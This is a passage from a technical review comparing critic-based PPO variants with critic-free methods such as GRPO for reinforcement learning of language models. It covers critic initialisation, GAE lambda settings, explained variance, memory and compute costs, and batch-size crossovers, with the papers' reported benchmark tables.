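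Asadulaev and colleagues also derive a testable prediction that the gain from reinforcement learning should be proportional to the strength of the value-gradient signal times the room for improvement among responses the model can already produce. They ran GRPO for 10 to 30 updates on each of twenty OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. The task was to copy a label, one of the letters A to D, and the reward was the probability the model assigned to the correct letter.

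The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60. Adding the starting reward to the predicted gain gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward. This is partly expected because models that start higher tend to finish higher. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that the task is partly a toy, with a reward chosen to be differentiable. The measure may help in choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning. But the answer is a single token, so the experiment cannot test whether backpropagation assigns credit correctly among the tokens of a long response.

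## Why critics fail on long reasoning and how they were repaired

Well-tuned PPO does about as well as the critic-free methods on summaries and short dialogues, but standard PPO can fail outright when responses run to thousands of tokens. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, GRPO reached 35.8 per cent on AIME problems and PPO only 5.6 per cent. Soon after training began, PPO's responses became much shorter and less accurate.

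The program that checked the answers ignored length, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the advantages. They traced it to how the critic was initialised and to the final reward shrinking before it reaches early tokens.

### A critic copied from a reward model

Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both take text as input and output a number. But a reward model learns to score only finished responses. It tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier the text breaks off.

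The true expected reward, by contrast, rises or falls as the policy picks good or bad tokens, but its average over many responses stays level. Suppose that average is 0.5 throughout, while the copied critic's predictions climb from 0.1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage then averages 0.4 instead of zero. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their own run, where earlier tokens had more positive advantages.

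Yuan and colleagues infer that the policy comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes less. This inference needs more explanation, because an error shared by all possible next tokens at a position cancels out, as any baseline does. More likely, some tokens make a text look closer to finished, which raises the critic's prediction. With λ below 1, that rise counts as credit, so training would reward reaching an answer sooner. Whatever the mechanism, responses no longer collapsed in length once they initialised the critic better.

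### A reward that fades

GAE weights the final reward by λⁿ when it estimates the advantage of a token n steps earlier. At λ = 0.95, the weight for a token 1,000 steps earlier is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

An accurate critic would make this harmless, because its predictions for nearby tokens would already reflect the likely outcome. But standard PPO also uses λ to build the critic's own training targets. The target for a prefix is the old prediction plus the GAE advantage. This sum is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the final reward. Far from the end, the reward has almost no weight, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions, on average those made twenty tokens later. Information about whether the answer was right therefore has to pass back through the response in many short steps, along with the critic's errors.

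With λ = 1, the target for every prefix is simply the observed reward. These targets are noisy but unbiased.

### Pretraining and separate settings

Yuan and colleagues' repaired method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy stays fixed and generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their rewards with λ = 1.
2. During training, the critic keeps λ = 1 for its targets, while the policy's advantages use a lower value.

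The reason for the second change is that a critic trained by regression can average out noisy targets, whereas noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy. Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true of the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline, but not of the later predictions that replace part of the reward when λ is below 1.

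With a pretrained critic and the same 8,000-token limit, they varied only the policy's λ:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

This reverses the result from human preferences and shorter mathematical solutions, where λ = 1 did best. At λ = 0.99, the reward's weight 1,000 tokens back is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so early tokens got nearly all their credit from the critic's predictions. Training still went better than with the observed reward alone, so bootstrapping can evidently help on long responses if the critic is good enough.

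The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the longest run, though the five-point drop could also be noise because the test was small.

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against 38.9 for GRPO in the same setting. Outside mathematics, their scores were close. VC-PPO scored 48.8 against GRPO's 49.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.8 against 12.6 on Codeforces programming problems.

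### A λ that rises with response length

A fixed λ suits only one length of response. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore set the policy's λ separately for each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Here l is the response's length in tokens and α is 0.05, so λ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. GAE then looks ahead an average of 1/(1 − λ) tokens, which is always 5 per cent of the response. The reward's weight at the first token is about e^(−1/α), or 2 × 10⁻⁹, whatever the length. That is far more than 5 × 10⁻²³ but still negligible, so VAPO also depends on its critic to carry credit back to the beginning.

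VAPO keeps critic pretraining and the separate λ from VC-PPO. It takes the higher upper clipping limit and the equal weighting of tokens from DAPO, adds a loss that directly imitates correct responses, and samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without any fine-tuning on worked examples, then removed the changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
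|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Without the imitation loss | 54 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| PPO with none of the changes | 5 |

Removing the three repairs to the critic and its λ caused the largest losses, which supports the diagnosis well. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61.

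DAPO had reached 50 from the same base model, and DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version of that model had reached 47. VAPO and DAPO differ in more than the critic, so VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO does not measure the critic's value. For example, only VAPO has the imitation loss, and without it the lead shrinks to four points on a test of thirty problems. Yue and colleagues did not run VAPO with a group mean in place of the critic.

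*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports success with a much simpler recipe: PPO with λ = 1, a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline. The 32-billion-parameter model started from the same base model as DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model and scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the training steps.

The conditions were less equal than that suggests. Yuan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has not released its training data, and a step can include any number of responses. Yue and colleagues describe the result as only comparable to GRPO and DAPO. Still, the result is clear evidence that PPO collapses on long reasoning because of particular settings, not because it has a critic. It also fits poorly with the 29.4 per cent that Yuan and colleagues reached with λ = 1, though differences in data, length limit and critic training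 could all explain the gap.

### Bounded predictions and full returns

In 2026, researchers went beyond pretraining and λ and changed the critic's output, inputs or internal arithmetic, or did without a separate critic network. The developers of each new method, like those of VC-PPO and VAPO, ran their own comparisons, using a single batch size for each task. Rankings may change with batch size, which a comparison published in November 2026 set out to test.

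Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for faults with a deliberately easy test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, using 1,024 responses per iteration. Any sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100 per cent, so a failure points to the algorithm rather than the model's ability.

Standard PPO failed this test even with λ = 1: its reward rose and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to PPO's clipping, which limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With a limit of 20 per cent, a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping applies, while a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96. They limited the absolute change in probability instead, which made training stable at λ = 1. Training became unstable again at λ = 0.99, so they could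 use that setting to test repairs to the critic.

One repair was to bound its predictions. If rewards are 0 or 1, an expected reward must lie between 0 and 1, but the usual critic can output any number. A prediction of 1.3 would give a correct response an advantage of −0.3 at λ = 1, and the update would make that response less likely. Qi and colleagues pass the critic's raw output z through a curve that cannot leave the valid range:

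V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

They also train the critic on the full observed reward, as in VC-PPO. Unlike most PPO implementations, they no longer rescale advantages to a standard deviation of one across each batch. When the policy solves almost every problem, the true advantages are close to zero, so the estimated advantages are mostly the critic's errors, and dividing them by their small standard deviation turns those errors into full-sized updates. Finally, they use VAPO's formula for λ with α = 0.4, which keeps the reward's weight at about 8 per cent at the first token.

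Their main experiments compare the complete recipe, BPCO, with Dr. GRPO and an older critic recipe. The older recipe has separate and length-dependent λ, but it lacks the bound and still rescales advantages. All three methods use the new clipping rule and the same number of responses per iteration. Dr. GRPO samples 16 responses per prompt, while the critic methods sample one and so cover 16 times as many prompts.

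On about 40,000 mathematics problems, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO did better than both alternatives in training reward and on AIME 2025. Qi and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On the version that had already had further training, BPCO beat Dr. GRPO, and the older critic recipe stopped improving on AIME 2025 within 100 steps. BPCO roughly tied with Dr. GRPO on the base version.

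When a judge model scored open-ended answers against a list of criteria, BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. These comparisons isolate the effect of the advantage estimate better than VAPO's comparisons do, because the methods compared use the same clipping rule. They match the number of responses but not total computation, so they don't account for the computation used to train the critic.

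### Showing the critic what the policy cannot see

The critic is needed only during training, so its input can include information that the policy won't have afterwards. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls such a critic a privileged value function. In Sudoku, for example, the policy is given the partly filled grid, and the critic is also given the solution. Without it, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to determine whether a move can lead to the solution.

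At λ = 1, the extra information must meet the condition that applies to any baseline. It may include a reference answer, or other responses to the prompt and their rewards, but not the outcome of the response itself. A reference answer doesn't change the true expected reward, because the prompt already determines the answer, but it makes that expectation easier for the network to predict.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared three baselines with λ = 1: the group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a batch size of 128, or 64 for Sudoku, and two or three random seeds:

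| Task | Responses per prompt | Extra information for the critic | Ordinary critic against the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 8 | Correct answer | Better |
| Predicting a program's input or output | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Worse |

Training with the privileged critic gave the highest reward on all three tasks. It also gave a higher reward than the ordinary critic on the puzzles when each prompt had a single response. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the extra information also improved the critic's predictions most.

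These are rewards on the training tasks, and test scores may differ. Qi and colleagues also tried giving their critic the reference answer. With their small problem set, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose faster but peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. With 40,000 problems, the reference answer helped throughout. In the experiment with the judge model, they gave the critic the judge's scoring criteria instead, which improved the critic's predictions but not the policy.

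The critics needed substantially more hardware. For the puzzles with groups of eight, the group mean needed two machines with eight H200 GPUs each, and either critic needed four. On the other two tasks, the group mean needed three or four machines and the critics needed two more. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of responses across methods, so their results do not show whether the group-mean runs would have caught up with the same hardware.

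They also found that small changes in λ near 1 can matter. On the puzzles, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training with both kinds of critic, an improvement that a search trying only 0.95 and 1 would miss. Over 8,192 tokens, a λ of 0.999888 reduces the weight of the final reward to 40 per cent.

### Accumulating value in log-odds

The critic in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments predicted rewards well overall but barely distinguished good next steps from bad ones. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar failure. They took responses from a PPO-trained Qwen3-8B-Base and sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response to estimate the true expected reward at that point. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate from one point to the next. It did so 50.34 per cent of the time at the first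 checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, which is no better than chance.

In one of the policy's responses, a sentence wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across that sentence, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Wang and colleagues' remedy starts from Bayes' rule. With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is a probability of success, and each token is evidence about it:

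new odds of success = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

In the running example, a policy with a success rate of 0.3 picks the good approach one time in three and then succeeds with probability 0.8. The good approach appears in 89 per cent of successful responses and 9.5 per cent of failures. Seeing that choice therefore multiplies the odds of success by 9.33, from 0.43 to 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into an addition.

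A standard critic predicts a new value at every token. TPPO's critic instead outputs the change in log-odds at each token, adds up all the changes so far, and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the same final rewards but uses a classification loss instead of squared error. Each change affects all later predictions, so the critic learns each one from the errors in all of them. The learned changes may still not match the true ones.

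Wang and colleagues trained on about 30,000 mathematics problems. Each batch had 64 prompts with eight responses to each, and there was a limit of 8,192 tokens. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics tests. SPPO's critic predicts a single value for the whole prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
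| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

With one response per prompt, TPPO scored 44.9 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter model, against 37.4 for PPO. On coding tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, it beat PPO by 7 points on average, and by more than twice that on LiveCodeBench, where PPO had made the model worse. TPPO's lead over GRPO was much smaller on Llama3.2-3B, at 19.9 against 19.0.

It is less certain that better tracking explains these gains. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained each kind of critic on its responses, the cumulative critic got the direction right 52.7 per cent of the time and a standard critic with the same loss 50.7 per cent. That two-point difference is very small beside the eight-point gain in accuracy, though it grew to between 4 and 7 points during full training. An ablation does tie the gains to the new design, since switching a standard critic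 to the classification loss produced only part of them.

VAPO scores no better than GRPO in this table, though it did in its developers' own experiments. In summarising their version of VAPO, Wang and colleagues list its clipping, length-dependent λ and imitation loss, but not critic pretraining, the change that mattered most in the original ablation. The result may therefore be weak evidence about VAPO as its developers ran it.

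### Reading value from the policy's own states

A separate critic may duplicate work that the policy has already done. A language model's internal states, the vectors it computes while reading a prompt and writing a response, carry information about how hard the problem is and how likely the model is to solve it. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use these states to predict the baseline. Their method, POISE, fits a linear regression to the policy's internal states at the end of the prompt, its internal states during the reasoning, and its average uncertainty about the next token.

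POISE samples two responses to each prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the states of the other, because using a response's own states would introduce bias. It fits the predictor by regression on recent batches, with the other response's reward as the target.

Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, code and science, and gave every method the same computing budget. The table shows average scores over 17 benchmarks:

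| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The comparison with RLOO is cleaner because both methods sample two responses and differ mainly in the baseline. With two responses, RLOO's baseline for each is the other response's reward, which is the noisiest case of leave-one-out. A gain of about 1.6 points is therefore plausible, but it would probably shrink with larger groups.

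In a separate test on mathematics alone, POISE scored 50.1 per cent and PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3. Predicting each baseline from the response's own states, which introduces bias, lowered POISE's score to 40.7. POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so its near tie with PPO suggests that PPO's separate values for each prefix helped little in this test, either because such values matter less than their supporters expect or because the critic did not learn them.

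### Testing whether the critic helps

Researchers can check during training whether a critic is doing its job. The usual measure is explained variance, the share of the variance in reward that the critic predicts:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why its sign matters. Let S be the variance of the true expected rewards across prefixes, W the variance in reward that remains once the prefix is known, and E the variance of the critic's errors. The reward's total variance is S + W. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the luck of the remaining tokens, the variance of R − V is W + E. Substituting both gives

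EV = (S − E) / (S + W)

Subtracting a constant leaves a variance of S + W, and subtracting the critic's prediction leaves W + E. The critic therefore reduces variance only if S exceeds E. When EV is negative, the critic's errors are larger than the differences it is supposed to detect, so it adds more noise than it removes.

After the choice of approach in the running example, S is 0.125 and W is 0.085. A perfect critic has an explained variance of 0.60, not 1, because the remaining luck is unpredictable. A critic with an error variance of 0.2 has an explained variance of −0.36 and raises the variance of the advantages from 0.21 to 0.285.

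EVPO computes the critic's explained variance for each group of responses to a prompt. It uses the critic as the baseline if this value is positive and the group mean otherwise. Pan and colleagues prove that the resulting variance is never higher than it would be with the better of the two baselines. The proof assumes the exact explained variance, but a small group gives only a rough estimate. The rule also uses a response's own reward to choose its baseline, which can bias the gradient slightly. Finally, explained variance is unaffected by constant errors, so a critic whose predictions are all 0.3 too high gets the same score as a correct one.

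Two experiments support the idea behind the rule. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, PPO's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while its gradients were large and its success rate was poor. Using the group mean for the first 50 steps made training faster and steadier. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, adding increasing amounts of random noise to a trained critic's predictions made the policy steadily worse.

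Pan and colleagues then compared complete methods, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for the games and for WebShop, an online shopping task, and a 7-billion-parameter one for mathematics. The table gives each method's best validation success rate, in per cent:

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
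| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

EVPO came first on every task. Its gain on Sokoban is large, but each figure comes from only 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the three-point lead in mathematics could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best, as the theory predicts.

A high explained variance does not guarantee a useful critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues' critic explained most of the variance but could not rank next steps. Qi and colleagues found a worse case, in which explained variance approached 1 while training was unstable. They had measured it against targets that contained the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to match, so explained variance is meaningful only when measured against observed rewards.

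Venkatraman and colleagues replace EVPO's switch with a mixture, which they call TETHER:

b = (1 − ρ) × leave-one-out mean + ρ × critic's prediction

If the other responses' rewards average 0.33, the critic predicts 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, the baseline is 0.57. Training starts with ρ at zero. After each batch, the algorithm finds the ρ that would have best predicted the rewards and moves the current ρ part of the way towards it. The new value applies only from the next batch on, so no response's reward influences its own baseline. The mixture can also be more accurate than either of its parts. If their errors were independent and equally large, equal weights would halve the error variance.

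TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried. It beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs in the Lean language, and matched it on predicting a program's input or output. On Sudoku it closed much of the gap between the ordinary critic and the group mean, but still finished behind the group mean. Yet ρ rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic was predicting rewards well there by the end. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the ordinary critic's poor early predictions held back the policy, which never caught up.

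## Cost, batch size and task length in comparisons of PPO and GRPO

A critic takes up memory and training time, but it may let the policy learn more from each response. Whether it is worth using depends on how much compute each response takes to generate and how many responses the policy needs for a reliable update.

### Memory

Training a parameter takes far more memory than using it. With 16-bit arithmetic and the Adam optimiser, a trained parameter typically needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

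| Model | PPO | ReMax, RLOO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Critic, trained | 112 GB | – |
| Reference model, frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB |

Dropping the critic therefore saves 44 per cent. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, training needs neither frozen model, and dropping the critic saves exactly half. These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that backpropagation uses) and the cache that speeds up generation. Both grow with the length of the responses and the number of responses processed at once.

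The measured memory saving for ReMax is close to this estimate. In the published paper, Li and colleagues report that ReMax used about 46 per cent less GPU memory than PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. In an earlier version, they describe training Llama-2-7B on four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. They found that PPO ran out of memory unless it offloaded some of its data to the computer's main memory, which is slow, while ReMax could train without offloading.

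PPO's 252 GB does not fit on four such GPUs, even though they have 320 GB in total. The software split only the gradients and optimiser data across the GPUs and kept a full copy of each model's weights on every one. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 56 GB per GPU for weights and 49 GB for its share of the gradients and optimiser data, a total of 105 GB on a GPU that has 80 GB. ReMax needs 42 GB and 24.5 GB, which leaves about 13 GB per GPU for activations and generation.

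Hugging Face reported that RLOO used 50 to 70 per cent less memory than PPO, a larger saving than ReMax's. A critic as large as the policy can account for at most half of PPO's memory, even counting its activations, so any saving beyond half must come from other differences between the two implementations.

### Generation and training time

The memory that ReMax saves can hold a larger batch, which also speeds up training. Li and colleagues measured the time for one pass through 45,000 samples of 512 tokens on the four GPUs:

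| Method | Largest batch | Generation per iteration | Backpropagation per iteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with offloading | 120 | 5.1 s | 52.9 s | 6.0 h |
| ReMax, with offloading | 160 | 10.6 s | 25.8 s | 2.8 h |
| ReMax, without offloading | 104 | 9.3 s | 10.9 s | 2.4 h |

With offloading, ReMax was 2.1 times as fast as PPO, because each iteration took 37 per cent less time and covered a third more prompts. Without offloading, it was 2.5 times as fast. The speed-up Hugging Face reported for RLOO grew with model size, from two times at 1 billion parameters to as much as three times at 6.9 billion.

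Most of ReMax's speed gain depends on fast generation. Let G be the time to generate a batch of responses and T the time to train one network on it. Li and colleagues estimate that an iteration takes G + 2T for PPO, which trains two networks, and 2G + T for ReMax, which trains one but also generates a greedy response for each prompt. At equal batch sizes, ReMax is faster only if G is less than T. In the runs with offloading, G was about 5 seconds and T about 26 seconds.

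Long reasoning and multi-turn tasks can make ReMax slower than PPO. If training one network takes time T and generation takes 4T, an iteration takes 6T for PPO and 9T for ReMax. RLOO and GRPO use every response they generate in the gradient, so they would take 5T for the same number of responses, only a sixth less than PPO.

The number of responses per prompt can make comparisons misleading. PPO normally generates one response per prompt, ReMax two, and RLOO and GRPO K. For a batch with 1,024 responses that contribute to the gradient, the counts are:

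| Method | Prompts | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ReMax | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| RLOO or GRPO, K = 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

If PPO and GRPO generate the same number of responses, PPO covers sixteen times as many prompts. If they use the same number of prompts instead, GRPO generates sixteen times as many responses and should learn more per update, whatever baseline it uses. Matching the number of responses is fairer when generation takes most of the compute.

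### Varying the batch size

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO at many batch sizes, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their batch size B is the number of complete responses or episodes in one update of the policy, and they compared the methods at equal B. There were three settings:

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
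|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a simulated two-legged robot run. Both normally give a reward after every action. Wei and colleagues instead gave the sum of these rewards at the end, to match how a text is rewarded. The terminal agents typed commands into an isolated computer system, and hidden tests checked the system's final state.

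Both methods used the same update rule, which ignores any token whose probability ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO up to sixteen. GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation in the language tasks, but the main control results use mean subtraction alone.

PPO's critic used fixes from the work on long reasoning. It learned from the full observed reward, and in the language tasks it was also pretrained. The policy's λ followed VAPO's length-dependent formula, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these settings give the final reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 respectively at the first token, so PPO bootstraps heavily at α = 0.1 and much less at the other two.

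### Alignment, noise and the predicted crossover

Adam and similar optimisers make the length of an update nearly independent of the length of the gradient. Wei and colleagues therefore judge a gradient estimate by its direction, using the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Let g be the true gradient and m the average of the estimates that a method produces. The alignment c is the cosine between m and g. The noise scale is

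ν = V / ‖m‖²

where V is the variance of the estimate from one response. Averaging B responses divides the variance by B, so the mean squared length of the batch estimate is ‖m‖²(1 + ν/B). Its average component along g is c‖m‖. Dividing this by the square root of the mean squared length gives the approximation

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

When B is far below ν, the cosine is about c√(B/ν), so making the batch four times as large doubles it. When B is far above ν, the cosine approaches c, and adding more responses barely increases it.

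Subtracting the group mean gives c = 1, because including a response's own reward shortens the average gradient without turning it. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic turns the average gradient away from g, which lowers c, but it may also lower ν. If PPO has both the lower alignment and a sufficiently low noise scale, it leads at small batches and GRPO overtakes it at

B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

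where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO.

As an example, suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. Heavily bootstrapped PPO has 0.8 and 100, and lightly bootstrapped PPO has 0.95 and 400. The expected cosines are then:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

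GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at (640 − 100)/0.36 = 1,500 responses, and lightly bootstrapped PPO at about 5,150. Even at 10,000, it leads lightly bootstrapped PPO by only 0.02, so the two could easily look tied in training. With λ = 1, PPO's alignment would also be 1, and GRPO would never overtake it as long as the critic kept PPO's noise scale below GRPO's.

The crossover moves in proportion to the noise. If both noise scales were four times as large, GRPO would overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO at 6,000 responses instead of 1,500. Longer tasks may increase the noise. Wei and colleagues prove that if the final reward lies between 0 and 1, REINFORCE without a baseline has a variance of at most CH, where H is the number of actions and C is a limit on the mean squared length of one action's score vector. The limit is multiplied by H because the score vectors of different actions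 are uncorrelated, so their mean squared lengths add up. Since CH is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the noise grows with task length.

On the control tasks, as the number of actions rose from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale grew from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient for each saved policy from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment with the true gradient was lower than GRPO's at every point they measured, but its noise scale was also lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training went on.

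Wei and colleagues also estimated c and ν at a batch size of 65,536 and used the formula to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. This is a good test of the approximation, but a better cosine at one update does not necessarily lead to a better policy after thousands of updates. The connection is even weaker for language models, where Adam rescales each parameter's gradient and some responses come from a slightly older policy. Wei and colleagues tested their explanation of the crossover with gradient measurements only on the control tasks.

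### Where GRPO caught up

The table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO led or tied with PPO. Wei and colleagues counted a difference as a lead if it exceeded twice its standard error.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
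| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
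| Terminal agents | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

PPO led at the smallest batch size in every setting except Pendulum with five actions. Within each control task, GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up with PPO as episodes became longer. The one exception was HalfCheetah with 200 actions, where heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead at a fairly small batch size. Comparisons within a task are the best evidence about the effect of episode length because the robot, network and reward stayed the same.

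Accurate baselines for each state appear to account for much of lightly bootstrapped PPO's advantage in the control tasks. Bootstrapping does not explain the advantage, since PPO's scores with λ = 1, where the critic only supplies a baseline, were within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO also covered more starting states in each batch, but this seems to matter little. In HalfCheetah, its expected cosine changed by less than 0.01 when it sampled sixteen episodes per starting state instead of one.

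With language models, the average test scores in per cent were:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
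| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, on which the model scored 20.0 before training. PPO's largest lead on these scores was 2.7 points, at a batch size of four, where GRPO had only two responses to each of two problems. Few developers train with batches that small. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO matched lightly bootstrapped PPO and outscored heavily bootstrapped PPO.

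On the terminal tasks, PPO's lead was larger and persisted at more practical batch sizes, reaching 5.9 points at 512 responses. At 2,048, all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another. This is consistent with longer tasks favouring a critic, but the two language settings also differ in model, data and training procedure. The difference in the batch size at which PPO lost its lead is also uncertain. With α = 0.5, that batch size was between 256 and 1,024 responses in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 on the terminal tasks. These ranges overlap, although the ranges for α = 1.5 do not.

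Each terminal result comes from a single training run. The standard errors come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so they do not measure how much the scores would vary with the training seed.

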